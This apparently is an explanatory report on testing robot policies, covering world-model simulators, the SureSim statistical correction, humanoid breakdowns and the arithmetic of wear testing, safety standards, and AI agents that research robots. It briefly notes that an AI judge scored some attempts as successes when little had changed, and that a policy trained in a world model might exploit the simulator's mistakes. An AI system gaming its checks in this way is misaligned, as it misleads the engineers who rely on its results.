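To test an arm in an ordinary physics simulator, engineers first have to build each scene with the right shapes, weights, friction and lighting. With a world model, they need only a picture to start from.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts each simulated test with the first camera images from a real trial, two from fixed cameras and one from a camera on the arm's wrist. The policy receives these images and an instruction, and chooses how fast to move each joint. Geometry then gives the gripper's new position, and the world model generates the images that the cameras would record with the gripper there. The policy acts on the generated images, as in the driving world models, and this closed loop continues for 30 simulated seconds. The world model never receives the instruction, so it can't simply generate the instructed result.

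At the end, GPT-4o, a general AI model from OpenAI that can interpret images, scores the attempt from 0 to 5 based on one frame per second of video.

Jeon and colleagues used this method to repeat tests from RoboArena, a project in which people at different sites compare policies on real arms of the same type. They ran eight policies through 4,186 simulated attempts. The policies' average simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their real scores, where 1 would be an exact straight-line relationship. The policies also ranked in nearly the same order in simulation as on real arms.

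The whole exercise used 100 hours of computing time on one type of NVIDIA graphics processor. A single processor would therefore take almost three times as long as a robot that needed no resetting, which could make 4,186 attempts of 30 seconds in about 35 hours. But a laboratory can rent a hundred processors for an hour much more easily than it can borrow a hundred robots. The same number of real attempts would also take about 167 hours of human work at the rate that Ma and colleagues cite.

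Despite the correlation, the simulated attempts are often unrealistic, with objects changing shape or falling apart once the gripper touches them. GPT-4o also scored about 100 sampled attempts roughly one point higher than people did, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had changed.

The scoring system hides some of these faults. A policy earns 2 points for approaching the right object and 3 if the world model breaks down at the moment of contact, even though it is then impossible to tell whether the arm would have picked the object up. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.901. Part of the agreement therefore comes from identifying which policies reach for the right object, which matters but comes before the hard part of the task.

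In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images so that the robot appeared to be in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or one of six other unusual places. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the results from ordinary rooms. They take this as a sign that world models could test robots for places too dangerous or remote for trials. But nobody has run these policies in a mine, so the result shows only that the better policies still scored better after the scenery changed.

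### World models that are too optimistic

Researchers need to compare individual attempts to check a world model more closely. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark for this from 2,989 recordings of real arms doing eight tasks. About half show a person controlling the arm, and the rest show policies succeeding and failing. A good world model, given the same starting image as a real attempt, should produce the same outcome.

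Earlier world models often failed this test by predicting too many successes. Ma and colleagues ran policies in closed loop on four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring chips into a container. The generated videos looked plausible, but they showed poor actions succeeding. The team's own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates, but the team still lists overly optimistic predictions about failures involving contact as a problem for future work.

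Training data probably explains much of this optimism, because most robot recordings show people doing a job correctly. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. The best of the six existing models followed the robot's commands about 60% less accurately in the failed attempts than in the successful ones. Tu and colleagues suggest that such models tend to revert to videos of success when given actions that should lead to failure.

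They tried to correct this without filming more failures. They altered the commands from successful recordings, for example by making the gripper reopen after it had closed on an object. Their model generated four videos for each altered sequence. One program scored how well the arm in each video followed the commands, while an AI model checked the physics with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object floated without support. Training then favoured the videos with higher scores. Before this training, the model showed a cup staying in the air after the gripper released it, and afterwards it showed the cup falling. The finished model followed commands almost equally well in successful and failed attempts.

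Tu and colleagues then used the model to estimate the success rates of six RoboArena policies over 90 sessions each. Its estimates correlated with the real success rates at 0.983 and were off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

This seems to have been an easier test than RoboWorld's, because the model received the full sequence of actions for each session. The policy apparently didn't have to respond to the generated images, so a mistake in them couldn't change its later actions. If the actions came from the real sessions, a team would have to run the robot before it could run the simulation. The actions may also have contained clues to the outcome, since an arm that has dropped a cup often goes back for it. An average error of 2.4 points doesn't show how many sessions the model got right, because a false success in one session can cancel a false failure in another.

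Another experiment gives some idea of how well the model predicts single actions. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy proposed four possible movements at each step, the world model predicted their results, and another program chose the best. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. A model that could reliably predict which movements would fail should have raised it more, unless the four movements were usually similar.

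### Realistic pictures and correct outcomes

World models' predictions also get worse as a test goes on. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows a bowl turning into a shapeless blob within seconds. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next images from real ones, but during a test it has to work from images it generated itself, so a slight distortion in one clip becomes the starting point for the next.

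Bardhan and colleagues trained a model on its own imperfect output. The model first generated up to nine clips in a row, then 16 alternative continuations. The researchers compared these continuations with the real camera recordings and adjusted the model towards the better ones. Over 11-second videos, the new model was more accurate than the original in about 98% of comparisons, and people preferred its videos 80% of the time.

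Predictions of how policies would perform improved less. Across three tasks and three policies, the correlation between predicted and real results rose from 0.796 to 0.822. Mistakes in ranking the policies became much less serious, but with so few policies, either change could be partly luck.

Ma and colleagues found that some common measures of video quality can be misleading. They examined entries from more than 100 teams in a public contest. People had already judged whether each simulated attempt ended the same way as the real one. Models whose videos had steadier backgrounds tended to predict outcomes less well, with a correlation of −0.45. One reason is that a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but shows none of the robot's movements.

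GigaWorld-1 reports a 14.9% improvement over a strong general video model. That improvement is in the average of six automatic measures, including how attractive the pictures are, not in predicting success.

How a model receives the robot's commands seems to matter a great deal. When Ma and colleagues gave the model the commands as an image showing where the gripper should go, the generated arm scored 0.35 out of 1 for following the real path. It scored 0.16 when the commands came through a separate channel that wasn't aligned with the picture. Developers can make such improvements at their desks, but they need real recordings to confirm that the changes worked.

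### Correcting a simulator with real tests

SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, lets a team work with an imperfect simulator. It uses a few real tests to measure the simulator's average error, then subtracts that error from the results of a much larger set of simulated tests.

The team picks n situations, such as particular objects in particular places, and tests the policy in each of them both on the robot and in the simulator. It also tests N more situations in the simulator alone. If Y is a real score and f the simulated score for the same situation, the estimate of the policy's real average is

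average of (Y − f) over the n paired tests + average of f over all n + N simulated tests

Suppose a robot averages 0.70 in 60 real tests and 0.80 in simulations of the same tests. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.10 on average. If the robot averages 0.78 in simulations of those 60 tests and 700 more, subtracting 0.10 gives a corrected estimate of 0.68.

Like Luo and colleagues' method for cars, SureSim corrects for luck in the choice of the 60 situations. Luo and colleagues adjust the simulator's weight, whereas SureSim always gives it full weight. Badithela and colleagues warn that estimating the best weight from a few real tests can make margins of error too narrow. SureSim's margins are valid even for small samples.

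They tried the method on a real arm moving about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They built the simulated versions with software that makes a 3D model from a single photograph. They also scanned the background, matched the cameras and tuned the lighting. AI could speed up this desk work.

Badithela and colleagues tested whether a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate could do the same with other objects. With 60 objects tested both on hardware and in simulation, plus 700 tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real tests alone. Getting an interval that narrow from real tests alone would have taken about 80 objects, so SureSim saved just over 25% of the hardware tests. It saved just over 20% with a version of Physical Intelligence's π0 that the researchers had trained further on seven objects.

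In another experiment with π0, SureSim saved no hardware trials. The object had been starting in one of four places, and π0 did noticeably worse with one of them, as the simulator had predicted. When the researchers dropped that starting place, the correlation between real and simulated scores fell from 0.59 to −0.05, so the simulator could not predict which attempts from the three easier places would go wrong.

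As developers fix a policy's obvious weaknesses, the remaining failures may depend on small differences in grip, friction or position that simulators get wrong. A simulator would then replace fewer real-world tests, even though the team needs more tests when the policy is very good.

The method's guarantee also assumes that the paired situations and the additional simulated ones come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues had to take their additional objects from existing libraries of 3D models, and they left out objects unlike any in the real set. A company could avoid this problem by scanning a random sample of the products its robot will handle.

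### How much a good simulator could save

Luo and colleagues' formula for cars also applies to robot arms. With unlimited simulation and the best weight for the simulator, the number of real tests needed falls to a fraction 1 − r² of the original, where r is the correlation between real and simulated scores on the same tests. With SureSim's fixed weight of 1, if real and simulated scores have equal standard deviations, the fraction is 2(1 − r), which is larger unless r = 1.

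| Correlation, test by test | Real tests saved with the best weight | Real tests saved with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.59 | 35% | 18% |
| 0.72 | 52% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 98% |

The correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 come from Badithela and colleagues' two successful experiments. The experiments' savings of just over 25% and 20% don't match the table exactly, because the real and simulated scores had different spreads and SureSim's margins allow for small samples.

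If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.5, the simulator saves at most a quarter of the real tests, however many simulated ones the team runs. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the number of real tests still needed by a factor of about ten. Better simulators could therefore have a large effect, but mostly once they are very good.

Chance may limit how well simulators can predict real attempts. Badithela and colleagues point out that a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same starting position. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in half of all situations and 50% of the time in the other half. Even a simulator that gave the exact probability for each situation would have a correlation of only 0.44 with the outcomes of single attempts, and would reduce the number of real attempts needed by 19%. Real attempts are needed partly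 to show that the simulator is right, and that takes many individual successes and failures.

### Two kinds of correlation

The formula needs the correlation across individual attempts by the same policy. RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 can't be used in it, because Jeon and colleagues compared the average scores of eight policies. Using 0.989 would wrongly imply that a team could skip 98% of its real tests.

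A simulator can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose three policies succeed 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on real hardware, and a simulator gives them success rates of 35%, 65% and 95%, but its failures fall on random attempts. The correlation between the simulated and real averages is 1, but the correlation within each policy is 0, so the simulator doesn't reduce the number of real tests needed.

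Averages are easier to predict because errors on individual attempts cancel out, and because the policies in these comparisons differ greatly in quality. The correlation would probably be lower among eight versions of one policy with success rates between 90% and 93%, but a team improving a product would want to compare versions like these.

A correlation between averages is still useful. If simulated scores have predicted the real scores of many earlier policies, an engineer can reasonably use a similar new policy's simulated score to estimate its real score before any hardware test. The estimate is less reliable if the new policy is unusual, or if it trained in the same world model and learned to exploit the model's mistakes. For example, it might have learned a careless grip that works only because the simulated cup never falls.

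### Choosing which real tests to run

SureSim picks its real tests at random. Badithela and colleagues suggest that future work could concentrate them where the simulator's results differ most from the robot's. This is a form of active testing, which uses earlier results to help choose what to test next.

Suppose that half of a robot's work involves rigid boxes and half involves soft bags. The simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for boxes and 0.5 for bags. If a team divides 100 real tests equally, it runs 50 of them on boxes, which the simulator already predicts well. The best division is 17 tests on boxes and 83 on bags, in proportion to the standard deviations. This gives the same precision as about 144 tests divided equally, so the team needs 31% fewer tests.

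The team must still count the boxes as half of the work when it combines the results, or the overall success rate will be wrong. It also needs some real tests of every kind of object, because it can't know where the simulator is wrong without checking. A team that never tested boxes wouldn't notice if a new kind of cardboard made them slip.

Teams can also run fewer tests by stopping early. Badithela and colleagues mention statistical methods that let researchers compare two policies after every attempt and stop once the difference is clear, without increasing the risk of a false result. If one policy succeeds 90% of the time and the other 40%, a few dozen attempts may be enough.

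### Ranking policies and certifying them

Simulators are already good enough to help a team choose among many candidates. The team with 50 policies could run them all in a world model, keep the best three and give each of those 900 real runs. That takes 90 robot-hours instead of 1,500. The simulator will often overrate the policy it ranks first, but the real runs should reveal that. The team should also occasionally test a few rejected policies on the robot, since otherwise it would never discover that it had rejected a good one.

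World models are probably most reliable for discarding policies with obvious faults. In one of RoboWorld's examples, a policy reached for the wrong object both on the robot and in the generated video. An engineer can see that mistake even if the world model simulates friction inaccurately.

Certifying that failures are rare is much harder, as it is for cars. If a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 94% chance that 60 paired tests will all succeed. A world model that always generated a success would then match the robot's results every time and appear to need no correction. But 60 successes can't rule out a failure rate of almost 5%, and running the world model a million more times wouldn't change that.

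Engineers could make difficult situations more common in the simulator and then weight the results to correct for this, as they do with simulated traffic. The results would still depend on how accurately the world model simulates a slipping bag or a crushed box, and current models make their worst errors when simulating contact.

For now, companies have to establish very low failure rates mostly on hardware. This is practical for success rates of 99.9% and even 99.99%. Showing that an arm fails no more than once in a million attempts would take 3 million attempts, or 100,000 robot-hours. A hundred arms running continuously could finish in about six weeks, but at the rate Ma and colleagues cite, people would spend 120,000 hours resetting and recording the attempts.

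A company could avoid most of that labour by counting the attempts its arms make during paid work. A hundred arms each packing one item a minute for eight hours a day would make 3 million attempts in about two months. Customers might accept this if a failure means a dented box, but are unlikely to if it could injure someone standing beside the arm.

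## Breakdowns and wear in humanoid robots at work

Every hour of paid work also wears a robot's joints, motors and cables, and simulators mostly leave this wear out. Humanoid robots have worked in factories and warehouses long enough to provide some evidence about breakdowns, but their makers have published little of it.

### Figure 02 and Digit

In 2025 the American start-up Figure AI put its second humanoid, Figure 02, to work at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, three at a time, for other robots to weld. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 running hours during an 11-month deployment.

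BMW Group, the customer, gives almost the same totals over ten months, which confirms how much work the robot did. It doesn't say how often the robot failed or needed help. Figure's targets were to finish each cycle in 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, and get through each shift without human intervention. Assembly Magazine noted that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets.

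At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours is 30,000 cycles, or an average of 150 seconds each. That is well over the 84-second target, but the robot may have spent much of the time waiting for the production line.

Figure's deployment at BMW appears to have been smaller than its chief executive, Brett Adcock, suggested. In February 2025 he wrote of a "fleet" doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune that a single robot was practising outside production hours and began working during live production around March (Del Rey, 2025, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*).

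The forearm broke most often. It had to fit three directions of movement into a small space without overheating, and a circuit board inside it passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. For its next robot, Figure 03, the company removed that board and the moving cables, and connected the wrist motors' controllers directly to the main computer.

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has far more running hours. Its two-legged robot Digit carries plastic containers, or totes, and was working in its first official deployment, at the logistics company GXO, by June 2024, according to Crowe (2024), in *Agility Robotics’ Digit humanoid lands first official job*. Digit has moved over 100,000 totes at one GXO site, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*. By June 2026 the company claimed over 65,000 hours across all its customers'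 sites, as Financial Express' *Agility Robotics to go public in $2.5 billion deal* reports.

| | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at customer sites |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 10 or 11 months | Since 2024 |
| Running time | About 1,250 hours | Over 65,000 hours (company claim) |
| Work done | Over 90,000 parts | Over 100,000 totes at one site (company claim) |
| Human interventions | Not published | Apparently not published |
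| Most frequent breakdown | Forearm | Apparently not published |
| Main redesign | Wrist electronics | New version meant to work near people |

Two newer BMW projects may eventually provide better data. Torka says in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that Figure 03 is starting to sort parts at Spartanburg. In Leipzig, BMW is trying a wheeled humanoid called AEON. After laboratory tests, BMW ran AEON briefly in the plant in December 2025, then planned a second test from April 2026 and a full pilot from that summer. BMW has not yet announced failure counts for either project.

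### Random breakdowns and wear

Some breakdowns are equally likely at any point in a robot's life. A falling part might smash a camera in the robot's first week or its hundredth. RAND's rule for cars applies to such breakdowns, with hours in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that they happen no more than once every 5,000 hours on average, a company needs about 15,000 hours of operation without such a breakdown. A hundred robots running nonstop would complete those hours in 150 hours, or just over six days.

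By this rule, even if nothing had broken, Figure's 1,250 hours would have shown only that its robots average at least about 420 hours between breakdowns. Digit's 65,000 hours would be enough to show an average of at least 5,000 hours if the robots broke down no more than six times. Digit's total shows that customers use the robots, but their reliability can't be judged from it without a count of breakdowns.

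Wear differs from random failure because the risk rises with age. Suppose a knee joint wears out at about 10,000 hours. Every knee would pass the six-day test above. Even if the hundred robots ran for 3,000 hours each without a breakdown, the rule for random failures would suggest an average of at least 100,000 hours between breakdowns, yet all the knees would fail at a tenth of that age. The problem would appear only after a knee had run for about 10,000 hours, or about 14 months nonstop.

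More machines can shorten the test only if engineers already know how sharply the risk rises. They often describe wear with a formula named after the engineer Waloddi Weibull, in which the share of parts still working after t hours is

e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η sets the typical lifetime and β sets how closely failures cluster around it. With β = 1 failures are random, and with a higher β they come later and closer together. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of its knees will last 10,000 hours, and that β is 3. The table shows how many knees must be tested without a failure for each test length.

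| Hours on each knee | Time if run nonstop | Knees needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 months | 29 |
| 5,000 | 7 months | 228 |
| 2,500 | 3.4 months | 1,820 |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 28,434 |

Halving the test time requires eight times as many knees. The number in the last row is no longer absurd, since China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). But that number depends on β. If β were 5, the six-week test would need 2.8 million knees. Engineers mainly learn β by running parts until they fail.

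But a 14-month test need not delay sales by 14 months. A robot working ten hours a day from Monday to Friday, as Figure 02 did, takes nearly four years to reach 10,000 hours. If the company starts a nonstop test on the day it sells its first robot, it will discover the worn knees more than two and a half years before its customers do, and can replace them in time. The test would not give this warning to a warehouse that runs its robots day and night, because those robots would reach 10,000 hours as quickly as the test robot.

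Frequent redesigns are a bigger problem. Figure retired its second robot model after about 1,250 hours of work, and if several robots shared that work, each ran for less. Engineers can learn little from those hours about how long the new wrist will last. Faster research would presumably bring new designs sooner, and a company that replaced its joints every year would never have a current joint that had run for 14 months, which is about how long it takes to reach 10,000 hours of nonstop use.

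### Speeding up the wear

Engineers can also make components age faster, which they call accelerated life testing. The safest way is to remove the idle time. Suppose a robot bends its wrist cable ten times to load each part, so loading 90,000 parts bends the cable 900,000 times. A bench machine that bends a cable once a second can do this in ten and a half days without a robot or a factory, and each bend can be as gentle as in normal use.

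Raising the load saves more time. By a standard rule, a ball bearing's life falls with the cube of the load, so a bearing under twice the normal load wears out eight times as fast. A test equivalent to 10,000 hours of normal use then takes 1,250 hours, or 52 days running nonstop.

For ageing caused by heat, engineers usually work out the speed-up A from

A = e^((E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test))

where T_use and T_test are the normal and test temperatures in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy barrier of the chemical process that does the damage. A circuit board that normally runs at 50 °C might go into an oven at 90 °C. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics, the board ages about 16 times as fast, and 10,000 hours of ageing take 26 days.

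The calculation goes wrong if a different process destroys the part. Suppose the board also corrodes slowly, with an E of only 0.3 for corrosion. The oven speeds this up by a factor of only 3.3, so 26 days of testing produces about 2,100 hours' worth of corrosion. A board that corrodes through at 5,000 hours would pass a test meant to represent 10,000.

Accelerated tests can also cause failures that would not happen in normal use. An overloaded gear may snap a tooth when a normally loaded one would slowly wear smooth, and grease may break down at a temperature it never reaches in service. Engineers would then reject a sound part or fix a fault that no customer would have. Extra speed can also protect a part, because a bearing that turns faster may build up a thicker film of oil.

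Engineers guard against this by testing at several levels of stress and taking the failed parts apart. If a knee from the laboratory and a knee from a warehouse have the same kind of crack, the extrapolation is probably sound, but this comparison requires some knees worn out by real work. AI could help choose the stress levels and interpret the cracks. A new joint much like an old one might not need the full 14 months, because engineers could draw on the old joint's history, but they would have no such history for a new material or mechanism.

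### Stopping a robot that balances

Breakdowns matter more when people are nearby. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that in an emergency, an operator can usually make a robot arm safe by cutting its power. A two-legged robot must keep its motors running to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall on the operator. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models now approach 200 pounds. Their makers say they don't know of anyone who has been seriously hurt.

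Melonee Wise, speaking as Agility's chief product officer, complained that the industry lacked even an "easy big red button" to stop a robot (Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*). For now, companies can keep people away from the robots. At one car-parts factory, Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage. The next version, Digit v5, is supposed to work outside such barriers, and Agility has over $300 million in orders for it that depend on meeting certain milestones.

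A balancing robot could instead respond to the emergency-stop button by sitting down. Neura Robotics, a German company, says that if, for example, a knee stops responding, its 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance and collapses onto itself if it can't. But an emergency stop that requires the robot to move can fail, because the power, sensors or software it relies on may be what has broken.

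Companies could test such a movement quickly. Showing that it fails no more than once in 1,000 stops takes about 3,000 stops without a failure, or 50 hours at one a minute. They would have to repeat the test on slopes, with heavy loads and with worn joints, since a robot that sits down safely when new may not do so after 8,000 hours. The test with worn joints can't begin until such joints are available.

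### The safety standard

Existing safety standards don't fully cover humanoid robots in factories. ISO, the international standards body, says its rules for driverless factory trucks exclude balancing robots, its rules for industrial arms don't cover the risks of moving around, and its rules for service robots don't apply in factories. It is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power.

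ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. By June 2026 its committee was reviewing a draft. A wider round of comments and voting comes next, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write the standard. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to robots in homes. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular workplaces, will follow separately.

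ISO's public summary doesn't list the tests the standard will require, but related work suggests what they may look like. According to The Robot Report, a study group on humanoids convened by IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, asked for measures of stability and tests of how robots balance and fall. ASTM International's *Proposed ASTM Standard Supports Stability Performance of Legged Robots* announces a proposed test of whether a legged robot stays upright when disturbed. Another new international standard is for comparing how well legged service robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), but it covers performance, not safety.

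Tests like these would probably take days or weeks. Most of the three years is spent getting more than 120 experts from 17 countries to agree, and a larger fleet or a better simulator would do little to shorten that. Companies don't have to wait for the experts to agree, because the standard is voluntary. But Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at an American automation trade association, said at the Korean conference covered by ZDNet that companies have no choice once customers or regulators demand certification.

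### Fewer prototypes

Better design software could save time by finding faults before anyone builds the part, and it should help in cases like Figure's forearm. Engineers can calculate how hot a circuit board will get in a cramped space if they know how hard the motors will work, and they can measure the life of a moving cable on a bench. Figure fixed the forearm by removing both parts, so it no longer needs to know how long they would have lasted.

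There seem to be no published figures on how many prototypes such software has saved a humanoid maker. BMW says the move from the laboratory to the factory went faster than expected, but it was describing trained movements, not hardware. The nearest measured result is the longer-lasting finger tendons of OpenAI's robot hand, which came from fixing parts that kept breaking. That change also made the next improvement slower to check, since a tendon that lasts ten times as long takes ten times as long to test to failure.

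To illustrate how much time software might save, suppose a new knee goes through four versions, each taking two months to design, one to build and two to test under accelerated wear. The final version then has to run for 14 months at normal load.

| | Four versions, research as now | Four versions, instant design | Two versions, instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the accelerated tests are complete | 20 months | 12 months | 6 months |
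| Until the full-length test is complete | 34 months | 26 months | 20 months |

A company that waits for the full-length test gets its knee 1.7 times as fast in the last column as in the first. One that starts selling after the accelerated tests gets to market 3.3 times as fast, but it must be ready to replace every knee it has sold if the longer test goes badly. Agility, which raised about $465 million when it went public in November 2026 (Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*), could probably afford to replace some knees. Selling before the longer test is finished would be much riskier for a robot that works beside people and falls over when a knee fails.

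## AI systems that research or operate robots

AI systems now do some of the research on robots, so researchers can measure the speedup instead of assuming one. A capable enough AI might also operate robots directly, which would make much of that research unnecessary.

### Language models that design the training

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, for two jobs that the ANYmal researchers had done themselves: writing the reward for training in simulation, and deciding how much to vary details such as friction and weight. GPT-4 received instructions to favour safe and smooth movement, and wrote several rewards as code. The software trained a policy on each reward, and GPT-4 used the scores to write better rewards. The software then changed one physical detail at a time to find the range over which the best policy still worked. Given these ranges,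 GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of details to vary, and the software trained a policy on each.

The researchers told a real robot dog to walk at 2 metres a second along a 5-metre track. It averaged 1.66 metres a second across the 16 policies and 1.83 with the best of them, compared with 1.32 using human-designed settings. GPT-4 needed the ranges, because without them 15 of the 16 policies produced jerky, dangerous movement.

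DrEureka took 3 hours, while two earlier methods took 10 and 20 hours because they choose the variations in the simulation by repeatedly training a policy, testing it on the robot and adjusting. Ma and colleagues still tested all 16 policies on the robot, partly because the simulator gave them no fair way to rank policies trained under different conditions. But no test had to wait for another's result. A 5-metre walk takes about three seconds, so running all 16 policies once takes less than a minute of walking.

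Picking one of DrEureka's 16 candidate policies at random would probably have been good enough for walking. It would have been riskier in the other experiment, where a robot hand turned a cube, because the best policy turned the cube twice as far as the average one and some policies dropped it. DrEureka therefore removed the sequence of trials, but the candidates still had to be tried.

### Programming a robot dog with and without Claude

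Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much AI helps people who have never worked with robots. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff into two teams of four and gave each team a day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude, the company's AI model, completed 7 of the 8 tasks, while the other team completed 6. On four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361.

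Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method after reading misleading claims online, and was stuck for so long that the organizers gave it a hint. But that team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking its position. Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference may come from who was on each team. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was very small.

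*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Over three attempts, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on the same four tasks, about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it.

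Those four tasks were nearly all programming. The last task was to write a program that pushed the ball back to the start, which had to detect when the ball rolled off course and correct it quickly. Neither team's program could do this in 2025, nor could Opus 4.7's. People did it by hand with a controller, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. The model was dozens of times faster on those four tasks but failed at the one that depended on the robot's interaction with a moving object.

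Anthropic timed the tasks but did not count how often anyone ran the robot. Much of Opus 4.7's code worked on the first attempt, so it probably needed fewer runs than the people did. Some of the human teams' runs revealed mistakes that more careful desk work would have caught. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds towards a table less than five metres away, and an organizer had to grab the robot. The team also trained its robot to recognize a green ball, then found that it struggled to see the ball on green artificial grass.

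### Agents that run physical experiments

By 2026, AI was also running the trials. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built eight stations, each with two robot arms and its own coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. People first helped the agents set up limits on the arms' movements, a routine for putting the objects back and a program for judging success. The agents needed a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to build the judging program.

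After that, the agents worked without people. Each agent read research papers, proposed a change to the training method, tried the resulting policy on its robot and studied the recordings. The agents shared their code, so one could copy a change that had worked for another. On one task, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, they explored at least 76 ideas. The most useful idea, penalizing the policy for straying too far from recorded examples, raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points.

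The agents reached a 99% success rate on several tasks, but Xiao and colleagues counted a run as a success if the robot completed the task within eight tries. The goal for the pins was 50 successful runs in a row. Fifty successes show only that fewer than about 6% of runs fail, by the rule that RAND used for cars.

Adding robots sped up the research, but by less than the increase in robots. The agents took about five hours with one robot and about two hours with eight to master Push-T, a task of sliding a T-shaped block onto a target. The time for the pin task fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. If Amdahl's law describes the Push-T result, about 69% of the work could be split among robots, and the rest would take more than an hour and a half however many robots were added. The robots stood idle while agents read records, wrote code or waited for the language model.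 In larger teams, agents also spent more time reading one another's work. Faster AI would reduce these delays.

ENPIRE saved more human labour than robot trials. Eight robots ran for two hours, or 16 robot-hours, about three times what a single robot needed. The form of simulation Xiao and colleagues tried could not have replaced that time. All three coding agents they tested solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed with the real block. The researchers attribute the failures to friction, contact and movement that vary between runs and between machines.

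### Five trials for each task

Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) cut the number of physical trials in *SimEX*. Their coding agent builds a rough simulation of the robot's workspace from a picture and a list of objects. It invents tasks in this simulation, looks for weaknesses in its programs and fixes them. Four copies of the agent do this in parallel, for 20 rounds each, before the robot moves.

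The robot then attempts the real task. The agent compares the recording with a simulation of the same attempt and corrects the simulator until it reproduces whatever caused the failure. The agent then writes four possible repairs, tests them all in simulation and chooses what the robot should try next. The five rounds for each task take about ten minutes of robot time. A person puts the objects back between attempts.

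In the final tests, the robot moved four plates into a container in 10 of 10 attempts, folded a towel in 8 of 10, and scanned and stowed two labelled objects in 8 of 10. Each of four rival methods succeeded at most 3 times in 30. One rival was a version of ENPIRE limited to the same five trials, far less practice than ENPIRE normally gets, so its poor result shows only that its approach needs more robot time. Another rival, which trained in simulation and never practised on the robot, succeeded twice in 30, so the five trials, though few, were necessary.

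Hu and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real robot, which let them run many more comparisons. On the barcode tasks, agents that repaired their programs straight after each attempt reached a success rate of 58%, compared with 85% for agents that first tested their repairs in simulation. Better language models also learned more from the same five attempts. Replacing GPT-5.5 with the newer GPT-6 Astra raised success from 67% to 82%. Testing in simulation and using better language models can therefore take the place of physical practice.

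All three physical tasks used the same type of robot. The 26 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 4% or as high as 30%. Evidence from other laboratories also comes mostly from simulation. *SEAR* (2026) compares how well seven leading models improve robots from experience, using 330 simulated tasks but only five physical ones.

### Desk time and robot time

Hu and colleagues also report figures that roughly separate research time from robot time. On the barcode tasks, each copy of the agent spent 5.4 hours thinking during the simulated stage, and the agent spent another 31 minutes thinking during the five real trials. With the ten minutes of robot time, the total was about six hours, less than 3% of it physical. By Amdahl's law, instant research would make the whole process about 37 times as fast. When Hwangbo's team taught ANYmal to walk in 2019, physical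 trials took about half of the cycle, so instant research would have made it at most about twice as fast.

These figures leave out the time needed to run the simulations and put objects back. More importantly, they cover only learning the task. Proving a 99.9% success rate takes another 3,000 attempts, or 100 hours on one arm. The table adds the time for such tests to the learning time.

| Work included | Desk hours | Robot hours | Speedup from instant research |
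|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | 5.9 | 0.2 | 37 times |
| Learning, then 10 test attempts | 5.9 | 0.5 | 13 times |
| Learning, then 3,000 attempts on one arm | 5.9 | 100 | 1.06 times |
| Learning, then 3,000 attempts shared by ten arms | 5.9 | 10 | 1.6 times |

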